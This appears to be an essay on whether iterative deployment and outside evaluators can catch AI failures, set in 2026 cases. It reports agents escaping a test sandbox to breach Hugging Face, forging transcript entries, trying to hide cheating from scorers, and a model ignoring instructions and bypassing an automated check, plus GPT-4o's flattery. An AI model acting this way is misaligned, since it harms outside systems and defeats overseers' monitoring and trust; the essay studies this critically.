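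| Medicare portal, June 2026 | An agent gained access to a portal of the US public health insurance program | Nobody until August | About two months | OpenAI's review of past agent activity, under way since July, has led it to notify more than 100 organizations |

### An update that its testers liked

GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The April update combined several changes, one of which rewarded the model when users gave its answers a thumbs-up. OpenAI's early assessment, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

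OpenAI had several chances to catch this before release. The update did well on automated tests, but none of them measured flattery, although the company had discussed that risk and its written rules for its models discourage flattery. A small group of users tried the update and liked it, but some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off. OpenAI relied on the test and user results and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

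VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reported that after the release, users complained widely that ChatGPT was endorsing delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI could see the problem by Sunday, two days after the rollout finished. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

This is close to the best case for release in steps. The public saw the failure, the company still had the old model, and it added the missing tests. The first condition held less well. Most people who received too much praise came to no harm, but OpenAI itself mentioned risks of emotional over-reliance and harm to mental health. With so many users, even a rare harm can reach many people, and restoring the old model did not undo what people had already done on the newer model's advice.

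The case also supports Yudkowsky's side. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that it was concerning to see the company release a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones it wanted. People inside the company had sensed the problem, but nobody with authority acted on their unease. A leader with an alignment mindset might have held the update back. Users had approved the update in OpenAI's small trial and objected only when many more of them had it. A test based on user ratings can easily miss a failure that users enjoy. Flattery this excessive is easy to recognize once many people compare notes, but a milder form might have stayed in the product much longer.

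### Failures in limited internal use

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work by itself for very long periods. Earlier models stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. OpenAI told the model to report one experiment's result only on the company's internal chat, but it published the result on a public website because the rules of the contest it was working on called for that. In another task, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions and took deliberate steps to get past an automated check.

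OpenAI paused access to the model. Staff turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions over long tasks, and built a monitor that follows a whole session and can halt it. They did this because each step in a long task can look acceptable while the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would approve. OpenAI then restored limited access and concluded that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment", since no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behavior.

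The conclusion is reasonable on this evidence, though OpenAI could not fully undo the failure. It quickly withdrew the public post, but other contestants had already seen the method. Six later record-setting entries credited the method, including one by a model from Anthropic, a rival developer. This did no harm because the method only made a small language model quicker to train, but a post containing something dangerous would have spread in the same way.

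OpenAI's check of the new safeguards was also fairly weak. Staff replayed a small set of the sessions in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and staff judged the misses to be of low severity. But one of those misses was a command that would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop, and it did no damage only because it timed out. The company had also designed the safeguards with these failures in mind, so the replay is weaker evidence of how they would handle new kinds of failure.

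OpenAI also reported that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards since it restored access. It published this on July 20, 2026, the same day it connected its agents with the intrusion at Hugging Face. Both statements can be true because the new monitor watched employees' use of the model, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in tests with OpenAI's monitors switched off. The fourth condition is that a lesson carries over to the next system. Here, OpenAI had not yet applied the lesson to its own tests.

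### An intrusion that the victim announced

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test of hacking ability inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that should have kept them off the internet. In its technical report of August 26, OpenAI gave the dates on which its staff noticed something and what they did:

- **Late May:** An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, through which agents that should have worked alone were sharing information. The team also saw agents reach the internet against the rules.
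- **June 27:** A security tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced the activity to a hacking test and the message board, and advised that the test did not have to stop.
- **July 5:** After an outage, a second alert led staff to discover that agents had taken administrator control of an internal software service. They took it offline and closed the holes they had found. The leaders of this response did not know how much the agents had been communicating.
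- **July 7:** The tests resumed. Agents were back on the internet a day later.
- **July 11 to 13:** Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems.
- **July 16:** Hugging Face disclosed a security incident. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer, to find out whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data.
- **July 19 and 20:** A third alert started an investigation that led OpenAI to its own agents.

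Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, highlighted the moment of discovery, when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials that the agents had collected and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

About eight weeks passed between the first sighting in May and the discovery in July. The June alert came two weeks before the intrusion began, so the alarms worked in a narrow sense. But the people who answered it dealt with the part of the problem they could see, and the people who had seen the other parts were elsewhere in the company. OpenAI said in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some of the early signals should have triggered an earlier response. For the second condition to hold, a warning has to reach someone who understands it and can stop the work.

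Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for sensors of its security monitoring tool. Someone who wanted to hide an AI's activity would target that tool first.

OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data, though the agents downloaded private code from Hugging Face and copied some private test data into a public dataset. The harm was limited because the agents were looking for answers to the test, not because of OpenAI's controls. A system with the same access and a more destructive goal could have done far more damage before anyone realized the alerts were related.

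Stopping the model also took time. By July 23, OpenAI had reported shutting down all work that used this family of models and had locked away their weights. Six days later, it shut down another version that it had missed. A plan that relies on switching off a dangerous system should therefore allow days to find every copy, although this delay was not especially long for a large company dealing with an unfamiliar problem.

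Detection was worse in the Medicare case, which fails the fifth condition as well as the second. Nobody can start fixing a failure they don't know about. When OpenAI decided to resume its hacking tests on July 7, the June access had already happened and could not influence the decision. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI has been reviewing its models' past activity since the Hugging Face incident and has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity tied to its agents. OpenAI deserves credit for the review, but the number suggests that the company noticed only a small part of the cases at the time.

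### From restored access to halted training

After the intrusion, OpenAI slowed work that came well before any release. In an August statement, OpenAI said it had immediately paused the use of its most advanced models in research for runs that could execute code. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported that the company also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tried smaller ones and looked for better evidence of alignment.

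OpenAI introduced new rules along with the pauses. It now requires automated monitoring of a model's written reasoning whenever it trains or tests the model with access to tools, if the model is as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the intrusion. For the most severe alerts, staff should halt the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI also said in a policy statement that Astra, its next flagship model, had to pass an alignment test before more employees could use it.

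The new measures did not prevent another failure in September, when a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI again paused the training of its most capable models, and on September 28, during that pause, it called for safety cases before frontier training runs continue. A safety case is a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the tool to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends it to development, including design, training and the addition of safeguards.

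This proposal is in tension with the July conclusion. A safety-case rule requires a developer, before taking the next step, to give good reasons to expect that nothing serious will go wrong. This takes some of the foresight that releasing in steps was supposed to make unnecessary.

OpenAI can still hold both views. In July it already wanted "the ability to pause or roll back", and a developer can use what it learned from one failure as evidence in the next safety case. But a safety case is limited by what the developer knows. OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox from which its agents escaped. A safety case written in June would probably have cited those tests, and it would have been wrong. A careful developer would therefore want to provoke failures deliberately as well as argue that they will not occur.

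OpenAI did this before it resumed training on October 1. According to The Straits Times, the company set teams of AI agents to break out of the strengthened environments and fixed the previously unknown flaws they found, including one in a data compression tool that many other organizations use. This is probably the best way to meet the first condition with a powerful system, because the developer chooses when the failure happens and is watching when it does. It doesn't find everything, though. In October, outside reviewers reported that a pilot review earlier in the year had found a weakness agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had since fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

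The pauses also show that meeting the fifth condition can cause delays. If a fix takes longer than building the next system, someone has to hold that system back. OpenAI wrote that its security work had brought "great cost and delays", which a developer with no lead might not be willing to accept. Lead time therefore matters even on the critics' view, because the correction they rely on uses it up, though they can fairly say that two weeks is far less than the two-year lead in Yudkowsky's table.

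### Harm before any release

Iterative deployment assumes that developers discover a model's failures by deploying it. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so customers could not have reported its faults and regulators could not have withdrawn it from sale.

OpenAI's records showed that, during training, agents had increasingly learned to probe their surroundings, especially when the tools they expected were missing or broken. Sometimes probing helped them succeed and training rewarded them, which made the behavior more likely. Tests with no known solution then encouraged it. The hacking test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

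OpenAI's products come with instructions, filters and a second model that reviews risky actions. The company had removed many of these safeguards from the hacking test so that it could measure the model's full abilities. When staff later ran the test with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software, the tendency to attack outside systems could drop more than a hundredfold. The measurement is meant to make a later release safer, but it means that people first run the strongest system with the weakest protection.

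Axios reported that, in the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta both said their models, like OpenAI's, had hacked real systems during testing before release.

These events support Yudkowsky's claim that a decisive failure could come before a product reaches the public. They do not support his claim about its severity, because nobody permanently lost control and the companies could shut the agents down. A defender of gradual progress can also point out that developers learned from the failures and can still proceed in steps inside the laboratory, as OpenAI did when it ran smaller experiments before its largest training run. But during training and testing, only the developer's staff, its monitors and anyone attacked are likely to notice a failure, whereas GPT-4o had 500 million users who could notice its problems.

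### When the model behaves differently under test

All the conditions assume that someone looking for a system's faults will find them. Bengio and colleagues reported that models are getting better at telling tests from real use, which undermines this assumption.

A test is less informative if faulty models can recognize it and behave well during it, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose one new model in five has a dangerous fault, sound models always pass the test, and the test catches 90 percent of faulty models that don't recognize it. If none recognize it, a model that passes has about a 2 percent chance of being faulty. If faulty models recognize the test half the time, that chance rises to about 12 percent. If they always recognize it, the chance is 20 percent, the same as before the test.

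The Hugging Face agents showed early forms of this behavior. Many of them reasoned about how the test would score them. Most of those involved already had the correct answer by cheating, according to OpenAI, but they believed the scorer would also check how they got it, so they kept attacking Hugging Face for better evidence. They were wrong, and the extra effort did not improve their scores. Some agents tried to erase or alter their records to hide the cheating from the automated scorer.

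OpenAI found this less alarming than it sounds because none of the attempts it observed to alter these records affected the logs used by its scorers and monitors, and it found little evidence that agents were trying to fool human reviewers. The agents also wrote openly about their intentions in their reasoning, which is good news for now because OpenAI's new safeguards depend heavily on reading it. The company believes that its current monitors would have caught the activity more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, although it had improved those monitors using what it learned from the incident. The attempts that reviewers found do not show how many they missed. The monitors would also have much less evidence to work with if a model stopped writing down its plans or wrote misleading ones.

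In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano accepts Yudkowsky's argument that an AI pretending to be aligned would hide its other faults as well, but he doubts that this changes the odds much. He argues that developers have to solve deception in any case, and that once they have, they can study everything else. He also thinks that they can study deception before any system is capable enough for it to be fatal.

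That is a good reason to work on deception first. It is less helpful for deciding when the work is finished, because a system that still deceives might pass the developer's tests for deception. Experiments on weaker systems are easier to trust, since those systems are bad at hiding their behavior, but the results may not hold for stronger ones.

Christiano expects that failures will often appear while they can still be corrected. He argues that no foreseeable way of building AI requires a sudden leap from low to high intelligence, since developers can keep training a system as its abilities gradually grow. The 2026 cases only partly support this view. OpenAI described the main model in the intrusion as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part but did much less of the damage. The long-running model differed from its predecessors mostly in persistence, and OpenAI found that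 tests designed for shorter tasks had missed its failures. A developer can therefore build a system that looks like a modest step up in size and still find that earlier safeguards depend on an assumption that is no longer true, in this case that a blocked model stops trying.

### What a run of safe releases proves

OpenAI's early fears about GPT-2 look excessive now that people have released far more capable models without the worst happening. Those releases are evidence against the next warning only to the extent that the next system resembles the earlier ones.

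Suppose that every release carries the same unknown risk of failure, like batches of one product from a factory. Someone who starts by treating every level of risk as equally likely would put the chance that the first release fails at 50 percent. After five safe releases, the estimate for the next one falls to about 14 percent, and after nine, to about 9 percent.

Suppose instead that the danger begins at some unknown level of ability. An observer is 90 percent sure that one of the next ten generations of AI will be the first to reach that level, and considers each of the ten equally likely.

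| Safe generations so far | Chance that the threshold lies in the remaining ones | Chance that the next generation crosses it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% |
| 5 | 82% | 16% |
| 9 | 47% | 47% |

Each safe generation makes the observer slightly less sure that a threshold exists. But it also rules out one place where the threshold could have been, so the next release is more likely to cross it. Someone who had wrongly warned about all nine generations would still have good reason to worry about the tenth.

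AI systems fit the second model better than the first, since developers build each new generation to do what the last one could not. The second model still partly supports the critics, because the observer's belief that there is any threshold falls from 90 percent to 47 percent by the end, and a person whose confidence never falls is not learning from the record. A warning that a particular AI system will cause a particular harm also counts against the forecaster if the system is released and the harm does not occur.

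Neither model accounts for near misses, though people learn more from them than from uneventful releases. The agents at Hugging Face got past tested controls, worked together without permission and entered another company's systems, without a person directing them. The incident also refutes the assumption that controls which held for earlier models would hold for these. Someone who thinks the threshold is far away can reply that the agents did little lasting harm and were easy to switch off once people knew about them. But OpenAI did not know until July 20, after Hugging Face's announcement.

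## Whether regulators and outside evaluators can make up for weak safety inside a developer

In the Hugging Face intrusion, an outsider caught what the developer had missed, but only because the outsider was the victim. Critics of the strict standards hope that regulators, auditors and testing organizations can look for problems that developers miss and catch them before anyone gets hurt. Some also expect outside pressure to improve safety practices at careless companies.

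### What an outsider needs

A regulator or outside evaluator can make up for a developer's lack of care only if it meets four conditions. It must be able to learn what the developer's staff know, including what they would rather leave out of a report. It must understand the system well enough to tell which facts matter. It must be able to report bad news without losing money, access or future jobs. And it must have the power to stop work when the developer wants to continue.

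An outside inspector needs access to information, technical expertise, independence from the developer and the authority to stop unsafe work, and one who lacks any of these can fail. An inspector with full access but no authority has to rely on persuasion, and one who has authority but sees only what the company sends will usually approve it. The four are also hard to combine. The people who understand the newest AI models best tend to work for the companies that build them, and an evaluator whose access depends on a company's agreement can lose it by causing the company trouble.

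### Nuclear plants, airliners and the space shuttle

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. That year, the companies that ran America's nuclear plants founded their own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a study of INPO by Joseph Rees, a scholar of regulation, is named for the companies' shared fear that one more serious accident anywhere could end the industry. That fear gave each company a reason to care about the worst-run plant.

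INPO's inspection teams included experienced staff on loan from other plants, who understood the operations they were inspecting. INPO kept its reports confidential, which encouraged operators to speak frankly, but it showed the plants' grades to the industry's chief executives at a closed annual meeting, where those with bad grades had to face their peers. Rees credits INPO with spreading a much stricter professional culture, which its leaders largely brought from the US Navy's nuclear program.

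INPO therefore had information and competence. It was only partly independent, since the companies it inspected paid for it, and it had no power to close a plant. Rees argued that INPO's persuasion worked partly because a federal agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, did have that power. At Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, INPO had criticized the management for years with too little effect. In March 1987, the commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators slept on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that senior management was at fault, and the chief executive left. INPO is the best example of outsiders creating care inside organizations that lacked it, but eight years after Three Mile Island, the worst case still required a government order.

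Boeing's 737 MAX shows the danger of a regulator depending on the company it oversees. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to approve a new airliner, but it lets some of the manufacturer's employees do much of the checking on its behalf. In October 2018 and March 2019, two MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down in response to a faulty sensor.

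The US House transportation committee reported in September 2020 that a Boeing pilot in a 2012 simulator test had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake, and had judged the result catastrophic. Four Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about the test but did not tell the agency. In a 2016 company survey, 39 percent of respondents in this role reported possible undue pressure. The FAA could have grounded the MAX after the first crash. It estimated that, without a fix, the software could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime, yet it let the airliner keep flying.

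The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return on February 1, 2003, killing seven astronauts. Foam had struck its wing at launch. Engineers asked for images of the wing during the flight, but managers never obtained them. Foam had also struck earlier flights that landed safely, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. The board that investigated the accident concluded that NASA's organizational culture had as much to do with the loss as the foam did. Safety staff depended for their budget on the program they were supposed to check.

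The board called for an independent technical authority inside NASA, funded directly by headquarters and with no responsibility for cost or schedule. It would control the technical requirements and any exceptions to them, and would decide what counted as an anomaly. That last power matters for AI too, because under a similar arrangement at OpenAI, someone with no stake in the hacking test would have decided whether it could continue after the June alert. Such an authority has far better information than a regulator because it is inside the organization, though outside the program. But it is still an internal safeguard, and NASA would have had to set it up itself.

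### What governments can demand

The European Union's AI Act gives officials the broadest powers. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and agents. It can request technical documents, evaluate a model itself, demand corrective steps and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market, and fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

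The EU's AI Office used its investigatory powers under the AI Act within weeks of getting them. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, it asked some of the most advanced developers about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models already on the market. It also wrote to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Mondaq dates the requests to August 29, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives August 24. If the answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate the model itself.

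A regulator that requests documents mainly learns what the company already believes about itself. If the AI Office had asked OpenAI in June how it isolated its hacking tests, OpenAI would probably have honestly described a sandbox that did not work. Insiders can correct such a description if they have a safe way to report the problem. The AI Office has opened an anonymous inbox for engineers, contractors and others with inside knowledge, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026).

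The larger gap is that the AI Act exempts research and testing on a model before a company puts it on the market. That exemption covers the unreleased prototype behind most of the damage at Hugging Face, so the power to block sales is not much use against it. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, quotes an association of smaller European technology companies that called Europe's response to the intrusion "silence".

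California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires the largest developers of the most advanced AI to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. It also protects whistleblowers, but it gives officials no right to inspect a model or halt a training run. In February, a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken the law, and OpenAI denied it, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026).

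California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, relied on older and more general laws when he sued OpenAI on November 16. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) lists two claims, unfair competition and public nuisance. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The state's information therefore still came from the developer. Bonta's office said that it did not know the full scale of the problem because OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported OpenAI's reply that it had been open about the incidents and that the suit singled it out for a problem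 every major AI company has.

Bonta wants a judge to order changes in how OpenAI works. Such an order could force the company to stop, but it would come long after the event, and no court has yet ruled on the claims. A coalition of state attorneys general had tried a quicker way. Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a letter calling on the company to stop the kind of testing that led to the breach until it could show the testing was safe. The letter could not compel OpenAI, which decided for itself when to pause and resume.

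New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies on safety plans and incident reports. Illinois will require outside audits, which could supply some of the information that the other state laws leave it to the company to provide. The audits do not start until 2028, and by then developers will have built several more generations of AI models.

Government evaluators can be skilled enough to find a fault in a model's safeguards but still be unable to confirm that the developer has fixed it. In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute needed six hours of expert work to find a way around the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every kind of request the model was meant to block. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem, but according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the institute could not properly test the final version, so the public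 had to take OpenAI's word for it.

### What METR and Redwood were able to see

The fullest outside account of the Hugging Face intrusion comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and behavior, and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI, which invited them for two days, then asked them back twice when they needed more data.

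OpenAI set the period the investigators would examine, from June 26 to July 13, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. The investigation did not cover the message boards that agents had already used in training, or the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs. OpenAI gave the investigators about 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning, and nine of its researchers spoke with them at some length. But the investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the main model, which OpenAI said its own researchers could not run either.

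The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Some agents deliberately risked failing their own tasks to gather information that would help the others cheat. At least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent, contained false entries, because agents had learned to make the record show one command while they ran another. The false entries the investigators found were small, obvious experiments, and they saw no agent succeed in rewriting its record afterward. Even so, these entries qualify OpenAI's assurance that it had seen no tampering reach its own logs.

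The outside evaluators also published details that the company left out. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* notes that OpenAI's report quotes almost none of the agents' reasoning, whereas the METR and Redwood report quotes it extensively.

The investigators had plenty of expertise but far too little time to use it. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens (words or parts of words) long. If each had two million tokens, or roughly 1.5 million words, someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need about 12 working days to finish one. At that rate, three people would need more than 20 years to read them all.

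Wijk and her colleagues therefore gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time. They also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about, and the investigators could not rule out that the analysis agents had lied. Relying on this model also made the investigation less independent, although METR took no payment from OpenAI for the work.

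OpenAI could also remove any information that was not already public, apart from the scope and terms of the investigation. The investigators said they had marked every redaction that mattered to their conclusions. One of these hid details of how the company had trained and used the main model, which someone would need to know to find the cause of the behavior. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had asked for investigators to look into the cause, including whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehavior, and to assess whether the developer's fixes would work. It expected a full investigation to take weeks or months.

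A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and called for access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates airline crashes. The board can legally demand evidence and doesn't need an airline's permission to publish. An AI equivalent would have much better information and independence than METR and Redwood had, but like them it would normally start investigating after the damage was done.

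### Evaluators with desks inside the companies

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged in September 2026 to place independent evaluators inside his company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Later that month, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House accord, a voluntary agreement that encourages developers to find "an independent external auditor or evaluator". Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report, notes that it has not been settled who pays the evaluators or how much they may see.

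Anthropic has gone furthest in giving outside evaluators access. In October, it gave six METR employees company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as its own risk assessors, but they cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of its models. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can insist on narrow redactions, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks they were justified. Both Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought much more control over what outside reviewers could publish.

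Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks an evaluator needs expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. Three of these match the conditions above, but Anthropic lists freedom to publish instead of the power to stop work. The company compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks. But bank examiners work for agencies that can restrict what a bank does or remove its managers, whereas METR can only tell people what it found.

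Anthropic's first choice of evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, is less independent than METR. Anthropic pays Accenture directly and already ran a joint business group with it. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* contrasts this with an open letter in which evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

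OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations on the day California sued it, and their terms are tighter. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets them out in detail:

- Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, to examine whether models could covertly work against the company and whether it would notice.
- METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
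- Transluce will spend six weeks checking the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

These are sensible subjects, and thezvi welcomes all four agreements, but he notes that none of them will involve checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

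OpenAI also controls which of its employees some of the assessors can speak to. Assessors can ask to talk to others, but none of them has access to the company's internal chat, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An assessor who could read staff conversations might have connected the warnings that separate teams saw before the Hugging Face intrusion, but one who could only interview people on an approved list probably would not have. OpenAI says that the industry has no standard for this work yet and that it expects to give assessors deeper access over time.

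Employees also need to feel safe when they talk to an assessor. In October, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whoever is right about the firings, an assessor who relies on interviews will learn less if employees are afraid.

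| Outsider | Information | Competence | Independence | Power to stop work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Can demand documents and evaluate models | Largely untested | Strong | Can restrict sales, but has little hold over unreleased models |
| California | Published plans, incident reports and subpoenas | Limited | Strong | Only through a court |
| METR and Redwood after the intrusion | Large but selected by OpenAI | High, but short of time | Partial; OpenAI could redact | None |
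| METR inside Anthropic | Close to an employee's | High | Fairly strong; narrow redactions | None |
| The four assessors inside OpenAI | Narrow and different for each | High | Partial; OpenAI sets many of the terms | None |

No row in the table has all four. The outsiders who understand the models best have no power to stop work, and the governments that have some power see much less of what happens inside the companies.

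### When the testing causes the incident

Outside testing can also create the dangers it is supposed to find. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on August 4 that two of its external testing partners had reported incidents in which its models went beyond the limits of a test. Google, Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models gained unauthorized access to real companies' systems during evaluations. The Meta and Google cases involved Irregular, an outside firm that tests the security risks of AI models. In Anthropic's cases, a configuration mistake had left supposedly isolated test environments connected to the internet.

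Testing a model is itself risky, partly because testers often run it with its safeguards lowered, as OpenAI did in its own hacking test. Outside testing adds another network to secure and another team that has to notice when something goes wrong. Anyone who uses outside testing to justify looser standards for developers therefore has to hold the testers to some of the same standards, especially on security.

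### Whether outsiders create care or only check it

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes a modest role for outside assessors, who confirm the company's claims about safety or add evidence to them, and help protect it against blind spots. On this view, somebody inside has to make a careful claim before an outsider can check it. The Boeing case supports a pessimistic version of this view. The FAA relied on what Boeing's employees told it, so when they kept quiet about the simulator test, the agency's legal power did not help.

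The other view is that persistent outside questioning makes a company careful, and there is some evidence for this in AI. METR reported in October 2026 that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks trying to defeat the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. They found several new weaknesses, some of which OpenAI says it has since fixed. METR (2026) also reviewed part of an Anthropic report on the risk from AI that automates research. It published its original review and an updated version, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report in line with the update. Both companies invited the criticism and seem to have acted on it, which suggests that outside review can improve a developer that is willing to listen.

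An unwilling developer is a harder case. INPO is the best precedent for changing one, but it had advantages that AI evaluators lack. Its inspectors could draw on decades of experience with reactors to tell a plant's managers what good practice looked like. Nobody has comparable experience with large numbers of capable AI agents, and in the METR and Redwood investigation even expert outsiders struggled to work out what the agents had done. AI developers are also rivals, so they have more to lose by sharing their methods and admitting their faults to one another than the nuclear companies did, which mostly sold electricity in separate regions.

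Outsiders are therefore most likely to bring about precautions that they can specify in advance. A regulator can require a company to watch its agents during tests, make one person responsible for every alert, or keep records that an inspector can search. OpenAI's failures before the Hugging Face intrusion were largely failures to take ordinary precautions like these, so good outside rules might well have prevented the intrusion, provided they covered unreleased models.

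Alignment mindset is much harder for regulators to require. An official who lacks it may accept a well-written document in its place, much as Yudkowsky expected that a new project without the skill would not notice it was missing.

The critics have a good argument here, however. If very few people have this ability, it makes little sense to require every developer to find one. A small group of them could work for an outside evaluator and examine several companies at once. But to replace Yudkowsky's technical leader, the group would need both his foresight and his authority to stop a project, and so far no developer or government has offered an evaluator that authority.

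## Whether several competing developers lower or raise the risk

Besides evaluators, the outsiders who know most about a new AI model work for rival developers. They have the skill to find its faults and a commercial reason to publicize them. But each rival is also building a powerful system that could fail, and each gains when a careful competitor slows down.

### What rivals can find and what they can copy

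In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on models the other had already released, and both published the results on August 27. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) says Anthropic's tests looked for flattery, self-preservation, willingness to help people do harm, and the ability to undermine oversight. The testers switched off some of the safeguards outside the models. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* says OpenAI's tests covered invented facts, scheming, jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules), and whether a model puts the right instructions first when they conflict.

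OpenAI and Anthropic both found that reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4 resisted jailbreaks, while general chat models like GPT-4.1 were open to misuse, VentureBeat reported. This shows that rivals can test each other's models and publish unflattering results, but it is weaker evidence that they can prevent harm, because customers were already using every model tested. OpenAI (2025) noted that it had since launched GPT-5, so its newest model was not included. Testing public models also could not have revealed how OpenAI isolated its internal hacking tests, the weakness behind the Hugging Face intrusion a year later.

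Earlier in the month of publication, Anthropic had barred OpenAI from its tools. Engadget reported that OpenAI had allegedly broken Anthropic's terms by letting programmers use Claude while they built new GPT models. A competitor that inspects a system may also learn things worth copying, so a company has reason to show a rival less than it would show a neutral evaluator.

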